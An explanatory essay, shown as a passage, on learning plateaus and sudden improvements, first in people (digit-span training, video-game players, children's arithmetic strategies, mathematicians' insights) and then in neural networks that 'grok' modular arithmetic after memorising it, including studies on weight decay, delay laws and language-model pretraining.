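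People also switched back and forth between strategies. They changed two to three times per problem on average, often calculating an answer they had remembered on an earlier trial. When they switched more than once on a problem, the back-and-forth period covered about half of its trials. This mixing can smooth one person's curve, just as averaging smooths a group's. If a person switches at different times on different problems, and sometimes switches back, their average answer time will fall gradually across sessions even though there are only two speeds, one for each strategy.

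Sudden improvements are easier to see when each problem is analysed separately. Evans and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Timothy Rickard in which people checked statements such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet, until they could remember the answer. Sharp transitions appeared in 71 per cent of the practice series. In around half of all the series, people occasionally went back to answering slowly after the transition, a pattern that the delayed exponential law described badly.

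Delaney and colleagues also studied one clean switch between methods. A man known as G.G. practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions, and after session 500 his teacher showed him a more efficient method for problems with a two-digit multiplier. Fitting a separate curve to each method improved the fit for every category of these problems. For problems with a one-digit multiplier, which the new method did not affect, separate curves made no difference in six of ten categories. On some of the hardest problems, G.G. was at first slower with the new method than his old curve predicted.

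### 25,280 individual curves

In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) looked for such switches on a much larger scale. They used scores from Lumosity, an online brain-training program sold by Hardy's employer. Its users played short games, such as deciding whether a symbol matched the one before it, picking out the direction of the middle bird in a flock, or listing words that begin with three given letters. Donner and Hardy took the first 500 scores from everyone who had played at least one of four games 500 or more times, which gave 25,280 curves from 22,460 people.

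A single power law accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each game's average curve (R² above 0.99), but most individual curves were better described by two or three power laws in sequence. Donner and Hardy used a computer to divide each individual curve into pieces of at least 50 scores, fit a separate power law to each piece, and place the breaks where the total error was smallest. Extra pieces always improve the fit, so the procedure kept one only if the improvement was large enough to justify the added complexity.

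Individual scores include random variation that a theory of learning shouldn't have to explain. Donner and Hardy estimated this noise from how far each score strayed from its immediate neighbours, then removed it from the total variation. A single power law already explained 86.0 per cent of what remained, and curves divided into pieces explained 90.7 per cent. Allowing breaks therefore accounted for about a third of the variation that the single law had missed. Using exponential curves for the pieces gave nearly the same result, so the long-debated choice of smooth law mattered less here than whether to allow breaks.

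The procedure was much better at detecting whether a curve had breaks than at counting them. Donner and Hardy tested it on 4,000 artificial curves whose breaks they knew. It found breaks in 18 per cent of the curves that had none, and found none in 22 per cent of the curves that had them. It got the number of pieces in a curve wrong more than half the time. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any claim that a particular player's curve had three pieces.

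Performance dropped at first at 78 per cent of the breaks. But in over 80 per cent of cases, the new piece of the curve overtook the projection of the old one within 50 exercises. A computer search for breaks may tend to pick out places where scores happen to dip, so Donner and Hardy also ran the search on artificial curves, made of similar pieces joined in random order, and subtracted any pattern that appeared there. The average dip and the later gain both remained. Player 3534's scores in Space Fortress also dipped before improving.

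But a break need not follow a plateau. A player might gain 1 point every 10 exercises, drop 3 points at a break, and then gain 2 points every 10 exercises. After 30 exercises at the new rate, the player, who was improving steadily before the break, overtakes the score that the old rate would have produced. Donner and Hardy's figures show how often learning changed course, but not how often it had stalled beforehand. They also leave out players who got stuck and gave up before their 500th game.

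Donner and Hardy think the breaks mark changes of strategy, which would explain why a player gets worse before getting better. But they inferred the strategies from the scores, and nobody recorded how the players were playing. They also considered whether several people had shared an account or players had forgotten some of their skill between sessions. Forgetting could explain the drop, but not why players later did better than their old curve predicted. The pattern was also similar whether the exercises around a break were close together or far apart in time, which makes long absences an unlikely cause.

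A harder task can produce the same sequence without any change of strategy. Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022), in *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, simulated a learner whose skill grows only when the task is somewhat too hard. Performance levelled off when the difficulty stayed fixed. When they raised the difficulty a step each time the learner had nearly caught up, performance levelled off, dipped and then rose past its old level. Raising it slowly and continuously led to smoother improvement. The plateaus follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about real people, but a teacher who moves a class up one grade at a time could produce them in this way.

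## What changes in a person before a leap, and can it be seen?

Researchers can rarely tell from scores alone what ended a stall. Donner and Hardy, for instance, had to infer their players' strategies from the same curves they wanted to explain. A few researchers have also recorded what learners were doing or thinking at the time. One of the best-documented cases is a student who trained himself to memorize long strings of digits.

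### How one learner got past two plateaus

The student, whom Chase and Ericsson (1980) call SF in *Skilled Memory*, began with an ordinary memory. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. If he got a string right, the next one was a digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was a digit shorter. After each string he described what he had been thinking. Over 25 months, the longest string he could repeat grew from 7 digits to about 80.

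On Day 4, SF explained at some length that he had reached his limit. On Day 5 his digit span jumped by four standard deviations, and he mentioned a memory aid for the first time. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to treat groups of digits as running times, such as 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When Chase and Ericsson later tested him with strings that he could not turn into running times, his span fell from about 16 digits to 13. Strings made up entirely of running times raised it from about 15 to nearly 20.

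Running times helped SF remember the digits within a group, but he also had to remember the order of the groups. After about 30 sessions he could recall 18 digits by coding the first 12 as three four-digit running times and repeating the last six to himself. With more than three or four running times he lost track of their order, and Chase and Ericsson link this difficulty to his first plateau. He solved it by sorting the groups into larger groups. When these larger groups filled up, he reached a second plateau. On Day 96 he tried using the middle of five groups as a peg for the others, which didn't work. On Day 109 he added another level of grouping, and his span rose rapidly.

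The timing fits less well for the first plateau. SF first reported the larger groups on Day 32, but the plateau that this new method supposedly ended lasted from roughly practice day 36 to 45. He may have needed a couple of weeks to make the method work.

SF's new methods raised the limit on his digit span, but much of his improvement also came from months of ordinary practice, which brought him closer to that limit. He made all the major changes to his system within the first 100 hours. His span was about 32 digits around Day 99 and 79 on Day 200, so roughly two-thirds of his total gain came after he had done most of the inventing. During that time, he needed shorter and shorter pauses to store each group.

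### Stalls that practice can and cannot end

Another of Chase and Ericsson's learners never got past the first obstacle. She turned digits into dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. Her progress matched SF's until she reached about 18 digits. She stayed there for several weeks, then lost motivation and gave up. She grouped the digits by whatever pattern she noticed as she heard them, and had no fixed system for keeping the groups in order. A third learner, also a runner, was taught SF's system and after 75 hours was slightly ahead of where SF had been at that stage.

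This comparison of three people suggests that the woman needed a method rather than more hours of practice, though it is not a controlled experiment. No one could have inferred this from her score of 18 digits alone, because SF had reached a plateau at about the same span and later improved, while she did not.

Some plateaus end without the learner adopting a new method. In *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*, Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues (2024) had 20 students tap a sequence of five keys as fast as they could, in blocks of ten repetitions. The students did three blocks in the first session and 20 in each of the next two, with a day or two between sessions. They were no faster after the first gap than before it, but they were faster after the second, even though their speed had levelled off by the end of the second session. The same schedule produced no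 delayed gain on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs.

Lowenscuss-Erlich and colleagues suggest that levelling off on a simple task means the learner has settled on a complete routine, which then strengthens during the gap. On a harder task, it may mean only that the learner has temporarily settled on an incomplete one. But the students had practised far more before the second gap than before the first, so the amount of practice could explain the difference even if plateaus played no part. Tired fingers may also have slowed the last blocks, so some of the gain may have been recovery from fatigue. The study didn't compare equal delays with and without sleep, so it can't show whether sleep matters.

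### Getting worse before getting better

If some plateaus end when the learner finds a new method, the search for that method might be visible in the learner's scores. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) proposes that the search often appears as a dip in scores. People who try an unfamiliar technique usually do worse at first, and they leap ahead only if the technique turns out to be better.

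Gray and Lindstedt reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. For a third study, they used change-point analysis, a method for finding shifts in a series of scores, and simple rules of thumb for choosing which periods to examine. Change-point analysis usually needs scores from both sides of a shift, so it is better suited to finding past leaps than to forecasting new ones.

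The Space Fortress records show one dip in detail. Players shoot at a fortress while mines appear and chase their ship. In hour 19, Player 3534 flew worse and missed more shots, but destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before. Destefano and Gray infer that the player was testing a new flight path, which made it easier to weaken the fortress, wait for a mine, and then destroy both within a second. The player used this technique much more in hours 20 and 21, when the leap came.

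An earlier dip, in game 74, did not lead to a leap. The same player destroyed the fortress so quickly each time that mines had no chance to appear, which is difficult to do but forfeits the points for destroying mines. The player's score fell by about 20 per cent, and the player abandoned the approach at once. Treating every dip as a sign of a coming leap would have produced a false alarm here. Destefano and Gray identified both dips in hindsight and did not count how many dips across their nine players led to leaps. The dips in Donner and Hardy's curves have a similar limitation, because the search began with the breaks.

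A new method may also barely change the score. Around hour 25, Player 4171 began hitting the fortress nine times instead of ten before waiting for a mine, after discovering that shooting a friendly mine counts as the tenth hit. This saved about three points per mine, in a game where good players score thousands.

Suzuki and Ohnishi (2009), in *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice*, examined a dip in much more detail. An undergraduate built the same small Lego model 2,325 times over 12 days and cut her time from 38.6 seconds to 2.83. Suzuki and Ohnishi counted 12 plateaus, each a run of more than 50 trials without a new best time. That definition is loose, because by trial 1,000 the power curve they fitted to her times falls by only about 0.06 seconds in 50 trials, so steady progress could count as a plateau.

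One episode was clearer. From the middle of the third day, her best time in each session of 15 trials stayed at 4.3 to 4.4 seconds for about 90 trials, then worsened to 4.8 for another 45. On the fourth day it fell below 4. Much of the change came in the step where she attached the fourth block. Two of her fingers were in the way there, and she could either bend them or open them outwards.

| Period | Trials with fingers opened | Sessions whose best time came with fingers opened |
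|---|---|---|
| Flat | 11% | 27% |
| Worse | 31% | 50% |
| Leap | 65% | 100% |

During the flat period, opening her fingers already produced best times more often than its share of trials would predict. Suzuki and Ohnishi think her times then got worse because the two methods were competing and she had not yet fitted the new one into the rest of the movement. A coach watching her hands might have noticed the better method before her times got worse. But each session has only one best time, so this pattern rests on few trials, and the researchers chose this episode because it ended in a breakthrough.

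### Children on the point of finding a strategy

Children who are learning arithmetic often discover strategies nobody has taught them. For a study published in 1989, Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins interviewed eight children weekly for 11 weeks, giving them about 15 addition problems each time. Jones and VanLehn (1991) report in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* that the children had learned to add 2 and 3 by counting out two fingers, then three, then all five. Seven of them discovered that they could start with the larger number and count on, saying "3", then "4, 5".

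The children were slower than usual on the problem where they made the discovery and on the ones just before it. They did not seem to be stuck, since these discoveries came on easy problems such as 4 + 1, and some children had already solved the same problem the old way. Siegler and Jenkins had included problems such as 23 + 1 to make the old method impractical. These did not prompt the discovery, but they led children who had already made it to use the new strategy more.

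Siegler and Jenkins found the slowing by looking back from known discoveries. Using it to predict discoveries might produce many false alarms, because a young child can take a long time over a sum for many other reasons.

Variety in a child's methods may be a better sign of coming improvement than slowness. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports Siegler's conclusions from about 50 studies that followed learning closely as it happened. Children who came up with several strategies, even wrong ones, often learned more than others. Variety may help identify children who are likely to improve, but it doesn't show when they will.

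In 1998, Siegler and Elsbeth Stern looked for an earlier stage of discovery, using problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. The shortcut is to notice that the last two numbers cancel out. They gave problems once a week for eight weeks to 31 German second-graders who did not use the shortcut at the start. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have calculated, they counted this as unconscious use of the shortcut.

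Siegler (2006) reports in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* that almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they could describe it. The group that practised most on these problems used it unconsciously for 80 per cent of the last three answers before a child first reported the shortcut, compared with 9 per cent of answers in the whole experiment. Some children may have known what they were doing but said they had calculated because they thought they were supposed to.

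The fast answers were a sign that a child would soon report the shortcut, but they couldn't be used to predict the leap in performance because it had already happened when they appeared. Children took an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use of the shortcut, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it.

This study does let us count how often unconscious use of the shortcut was followed by awareness of it. Within five problems of first using the shortcut unconsciously, 80 per cent of the children reported it. But nearly all of them reported it eventually, so there were few cases in which unconscious use could have been a false alarm. The discovery also did not reliably carry over to later practice. A week later, fewer than 35 per cent of the children used the shortcut on each of the first four problems, though more than 90 per cent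 were using it by the end of that session.

Children's gestures can also reveal ideas they don't put into words. Susan Goldin-Meadow, Martha Alibali and others have studied children who describe one strategy while gesturing another. On 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, for example, a child may say she added all the numbers on the left while pointing to the 5 on each side. Children who produce many of these mismatches before a lesson tend to learn more from it.

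Disagreement between a child's gestures and speech is closer to a real prediction than the other signs, because the researchers recorded the gestures before measuring the learning. Researchers who follow every child they teach can also count the false alarms, which are the children whose gestures and speech disagreed but who learned nothing from the lesson. The disagreement indicates which children are ready to learn from teaching, but not when a child working alone will leap. Observing it takes no special equipment, unlike detecting the brain signals that precede some people's switch to a colour rule.

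### Tipping points and critical slowing

Some researchers think a leap resembles a physical system tipping from one stable state to another. They look for general signs of instability, which they could detect without knowing what the learner is about to discover.

One such sign is critical slowing. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. As some systems approach a tipping point, the force that pulls them back weakens and they take longer to recover, so the effects of successive disturbances pile up. Suppose that performance makes up a share k of the gap to its usual level on each trial, while random disturbances with standard deviation s keep knocking it away. The variance of performance is then:

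variance = s² / (1 − (1 − k)²)

If s is 1 and k is 0.5, the variance is 1.3. If k falls to 0.1, the variance rises to 5.3, even though the disturbances are no larger. The correlation between neighbouring trials also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9, so each result is more like the one before it. An observer could therefore look for slower recovery directly, or for more variation and longer runs of good or bad results.

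In 2009 Damian Stephen and colleagues looked for a related sign in people predicting which way the last gear in a chain would turn. People usually start by tracing the motion from gear to gear with a finger. Later, many notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and no longer need to trace. The researchers reported that finger movements became more disordered and then more orderly before people discovered this rule. When the researchers made the task environment less predictable, people discovered the rule sooner, which suggests that disorder may help to cause the change. But the researchers identified the pattern after the sessions had ended. To test whether it can predict the discovery, they would have to choose a threshold in advance and count the people who crossed it without finding the rule.

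Expert mathematics is harder to study through the movement of a single finger. In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025), Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from a difficult student competition. Their main analysis covered six people, who each attempted two proofs, for a total of 4 hours and 5 minutes. One researcher, who did not know the hypothesis, recorded each time a mathematician's attention moved to a different piece of writing or drawing. Another marked each spoken sign of insight, such as "aha", and found 24.

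The researchers measured how unexpected each shift of attention was using surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of that shift given the person's behaviour over the previous 60 seconds. One mathematician usually looked from a line she had drawn to a nearby list of numbers. That move had a probability of 0.44 and an average surprisal of 1.2. About 30 seconds before an insight, she looked from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board, a move with a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of 3.2.

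Average surprisal was 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.07 at other times, and it began to rise more than two minutes before the insight. To check that the rise did not simply reflect how often people used each part of the board, Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the order of the shifts 500 times. Increases as large as the real one were rare in the shuffled data (P = 0.03).

The difference is small for an alarm meant to predict insights. A surprisal of 1.07 corresponds to a probability of 48 per cent, and 1.23 corresponds to 43 per cent, so a typical move was only slightly less expected before an insight. Insights were also frequent, at about one every ten minutes. The two minutes before each insight add up to as much as a fifth of the total time, so a random alarm could be correct as often as one time in five. Tabatabaeian and colleagues started from known insights and did not report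 how often surprisal rose when no insight followed. The mathematicians may also have had the idea some time before they said "aha", just as Siegler's children used the shortcut before they reported it. In that case, some of the unusual moves were part of the insight.

They demonstrated critical slowing in a simulation. It describes understanding, U, on a scale from 0 for confusion to 1 for full understanding:

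dU/dt = γI − F

I is the drive towards new ideas, F is the pull back towards the old ones, and γ sets the strength of the drive. The pull equals U(1 − U), where U is understanding, and it peaks at 0.25 when U is 0.5. As long as γ is below about 0.26, a confused mathematician can stay confused, because the pull cancels the drive at some low level of understanding. Above that value, the drive exceeds the pull at every level of understanding, and understanding rises rapidly. Close to the threshold, the pull barely increases when understanding rises a little, so disturbances fade slowly. The equation implies that recovery takes about four times as long when γ is 0.25 as when it is 0.1.

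As γ rose in the simulation, understanding varied increasingly and behaviour became less predictable. The real mathematicians also became less predictable, but nobody disturbed them and timed their recovery, so the study does not establish critical slowing in people. Tabatabaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematicians may have become less predictable because they decided to try something different after making no progress. A more direct test would interrupt learners repeatedly during a plateau and measure how many trials they took to return to their previous level.

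Even a reliable sign of instability would not predict leaps caused by something outside the learner. The mental calculator G.G. changed methods after session 500 because his teacher showed him a better one, and no one could have predicted that from his earlier solution times.

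## Why do some networks memorise first and generalise much later?

Will Reynolds stopped improving at the Morse code he was practising, whereas a network that groks has already mastered its practice examples and stops improving only on new ones.

### The discovery

Researchers at OpenAI came across grokking while training small networks to fill in arithmetic tables. According to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM, they had accidentally left a network training for much longer than usual. The best-known example, from *Grokking* (2022) by Power, Burda and colleagues, is division modulo 97. As in Zhao's example with 5, arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y.

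Power and colleagues trained a network with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible questions and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size. Within 1,000 steps it answered almost all the training questions correctly. It barely generalised until about step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the new questions. Its loss on new questions rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which made further training look harmful.

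The jump looks more sudden than it was because the published plot uses a logarithmic axis. Accuracy on new questions may have climbed for as many as 900,000 steps, much longer than it had stayed flat.

The wait depends heavily on how many examples the network has. Power and colleagues trained networks on various shares of the table for another task, combining rearrangements of five objects. At around 25 to 30 per cent, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, performance on old and new questions rose together, without the delay. On a few operations, networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

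### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network added numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle.

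Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7, which gives 2, illustrates the method. The numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, each 51.4 degrees further round than the last. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, and adding 4 means turning another 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The network represents each number a by the heights of waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is how many times the wave repeats as a runs through all the numbers. School trigonometry provides a way to combine two numbers:

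cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and the right answer always gives such an angle. In the example, c = 2 makes a + b − c equal to 7, so the angle is k turns. The table shows the scores that three different waves give to each possible answer.

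| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any one of these waves is enough to identify 2, but with 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on a single wave scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Adding several waves widens the gap, because they all peak together only at the right answer. The network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

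Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five waves, but the loss improved when they removed everything else.

### What changes while the test score is flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the finished network used, they looked for them earlier in training, using two main measurements. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves are kept in its output, so it falls as the circuit for adding on a circle improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when those waves are removed from its output, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

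The network memorised until about step 1,400. Training loss fell, and so did excluded loss, which means the network was getting its training answers right without the five waves. Restricted loss stayed high.

From then until about step 9,400, training loss and test loss stayed flat while the circuit formed. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually replacing its stored answers with a rule. The total size of its weights also shrank.

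Test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call clean-up (about step 9,400 to step 14,000). The circuit already worked by then, and training was removing what remained of the memorised answers. The weights shrank faster, and the embedding and output parts of the network became more concentrated on a few waves.

The working circuit probably did so little for the test score because the memorised part still produced wrong outputs for pairs it had not been trained on. Suppose the circuit adds 3 points to the right answer while the memorised part adds 5 to a wrong one, so the network gets the question wrong. If the balance gradually shifts to 4.1 against 3.9, the network starts getting it right, and its answers to many other questions may become correct at about the same time.

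Grokking involves real hidden progress, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as the most complete demonstration of such progress. But the evidence is retrospective, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Their measures also may not work for every network that learns the same method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that changing the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes of weights, can spread the same wave-based calculation across nearly the whole network, so a researcher waiting for it to concentrate in a few places could miss it.

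### Why the rule wins

Weight decay is an obvious suspect. It adds a penalty to what training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

λ sets how strong the penalty is. Once the network predicts its training examples almost perfectly, it can reduce the total further mainly by making equally good predictions with smaller weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that, with enough training examples, a general rule needs less weight than memorisation. Memorising another example takes more weight, but a rule that already covers the example needs no change. Suppose, with invented figures, that each memorised example needs one unit of weight and the rule needs 1,500 in total. Memorisation then needs less weight than the rule for 1,000 examples, but more for 4,000. If the network learns to memorise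 first, training can later lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers.

This account predicts, surprisingly, that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising and lose its ability to answer new questions if researchers continue training it on a small enough subset of the same examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it ungrokking. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on new questions fell almost to zero. Changing the strength of the weight decay did not change this threshold, as the theory predicted, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both solutions without changing which is penalised less.

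Varma and colleagues also tested cases where the two solutions are about equally efficient. Out of 200 runs with suitable amounts of data, at least six ended with the network only partly generalising, including one that settled at 83 per cent accuracy on new questions. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps, or went through several plateaus, before generalising fully. They suspect that each rise came from a more efficient circuit that had taken longer to learn. If so, grokking can involve several plateaus.

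The theory explains less about why the rule takes so long to learn. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues made learning slow by giving the rule two parts whose strengths multiply. If one part has a strength of 0.01, increasing the other by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.001, so training strengthens both slowly at first. As they grow, changing either part affects the output more, and learning speeds up. This is a plausible way for a circuit to start slowly, but they assumed it and did not find it in a real network. They list the slowness of general circuits among the open questions.

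### Fitting the data without learning new features

The original run on division modulo 97 had no weight decay, so a penalty on weights can't be the whole explanation. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer another reason for the delay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network's features, the input patterns its internal units respond to, start out random. The network can often fit the training examples by combining these features well, without changing them much, which researchers call lazy learning. If answering new questions well requires better features, the network can't do it until its features change.

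One of their tasks shows why the amount of data matters. The correct output depends on a single direction in an input of D numbers, and the network has to learn which one. With its original features, it would need on the order of D² examples to generalise, or roughly 10,000 if D is 100. If it learns new features, it needs on the order of D, or roughly 100. With 1,000 examples, it could fit the training data early and generalise much later, once it has learned new features.

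Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny adjustments to the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features hardly change. A larger constant lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it, including in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Some of their networks grokked without weight decay and while their weights were growing, which is evidence against any theory in which the weights must shrink.

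This can also explain the earlier results in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which used the idea that generalisation depends on the size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Kumar and colleagues point out that large initial weights make a network learn lazily, so the size may matter because of its effect on features.

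The two explanations can be combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a better one among the many solutions that fit the training data. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift, and without it generalisation tends to come later and less sharply.

### When the computer rounds the error to zero

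*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the delay to how a network can keep reducing its loss after it has memorised the training examples. A network gives every possible answer a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once the network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores. If there are two possible answers with scores of 2 and 1, the right one has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13, although the network has learned nothing new about the task.

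Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorisation, updates to the weights pointed largely in this direction, so they mostly made the network more confident in answers it already had. Eventually the scores grew so far apart that the computer could no longer add them accurately. If the right answer leads another by 17 points, softmax has to add about 0.00000004 to 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the loss on that example becomes zero and the right answer no longer contributes to the weight updates.

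On this account, a network without regularisation should stop improving when the rounding starts, and more precise arithmetic should delay this. Both predictions held. Replacing softmax with a version that avoids the rounding made networks grok without weight decay, again while their weights grew. Prieto and colleagues then removed the part of each update that only rescaled the weights. One network trained this way reached 100 per cent accuracy on new questions within 400 steps, without an earlier period of memorisation.

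This result suggests that the rule was not inherently slow to learn. Most of the delay may have come from updates that mainly increased the network's confidence. The change could have helped in some other way, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must memorise first and then clean up.

The delay also depends on how easy the examples are to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number with 14 binary digits instead of 113 separate inputs, accuracy on the training questions and on new ones rose together. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) made roughly the opposite change, adding irrelevant information to the inputs, and this induced grokking. They also found grokking in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression, so at least some grokking doesn't require circuits or new features.

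### A law for the length of the delay

None of these experiments gives a simple formula for how long a network takes to generalise after memorising. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by controlling the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Networks trained normally on addition modulo 59 all grokked at about the same norm. The researchers then trained more networks, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

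| Weights held at | Typical steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual size | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × usual size | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × usual size | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × usual size | 27,925 |

The networks did not need to reach the usual size before they could generalise. They grokked at whatever size Khanh and colleagues chose, but larger weights made the wait much longer. Over most of this range it followed an exponential law:

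T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

T is the number of steps before the network generalises, and ρ is the size of its weights relative to the usual size. Every increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubles T. The growth slows for the largest weights, so the last figure in the table is lower than the formula predicts. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because they soon drifted back.

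Khanh and colleagues first concluded that large weights prevent grokking, based on an experiment that stopped after 20,000 steps. In a longer experiment, none of the networks at 1.30 times the usual size had generalised by that point, but every network eventually did. The earlier experiment had stopped during a plateau, which they mistook for a permanent failure to generalise.

When the weights can shrink freely, the relation is different. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), by the same group, predicts:

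delay ≈ ln(V₁/V₂) / (2κηλ)

V₁ is the sum of squared weights when the network has memorised its examples, V₂ is the sum at which it generalises, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and κ is a constant. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks each weight by a fixed percentage at each step, so shrinking V to a quarter takes twice as long as shrinking it to a half. The formula predicts that doubling the weight decay halves the delay. Across 293 runs on three kinds of task, delays followed this pattern closely.

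These laws apply to a narrow group of networks. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and is standard in language models, largely broke the link between overall weight size and delay. In an attention network without it, the exponential law held again, but with an exponent about twice as large. Kumar's and Prieto's networks grokked while their weights grew, so shrinking weights can't be necessary in general. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), from the same group as the delay laws, reports that a change in the network's internal representations, rather than in its weight size, comes just before generalisation.

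Researchers can therefore lengthen, shorten or remove the delay in several ways, but no single theory covers them all. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews the recent proposals and reaches the same conclusion. I think choosing one theory would overstate the evidence, since the experiments change different things and most of them work.

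### Does this happen in large language models?

Most grokking experiments show a small network the same few thousand examples thousands of times. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model usually processes a huge collection of text about once. It has less opportunity to memorise any one example, and its training examples are not neatly separated from new ones.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. They then briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Performance usually began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of related text, and the lag was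 longer for mathematics and coding. This sequence of memorisation and then improvement happened at different times for different groups of text, so the model had no single moment of grokking.

Their most dramatic curves are less convincing. They grouped test questions by the step from which the model consistently answered them correctly, then plotted each group's accuracy. Grouping questions this way largely guarantees a jump at that step, even if the model's ability was improving smoothly. A low loss is also a doubtful sign of memorisation here, because a model can accurately predict text it hasn't yet read.

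Their evidence of hidden change does not depend on those curves. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After its loss on a set of texts settled, its routes for different texts kept becoming more alike, which suggests that it was finding more shared ways to process them.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues criticise Li's team for the extra training, which makes it hard to tell what pretraining alone achieved, and for having no separate set of unseen examples. They built a closer equivalent of grokking using pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the crucial phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches",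 had appeared word for word in the training text.

They trained models with 35 million to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps. For five kinds of grammar, their main model took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80 per cent accuracy on unseen phrases than on phrases it had seen. A sixth kind showed no lag. The gap in probability between the good and bad sentences generally grew over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not just a result of how accuracy was scored.

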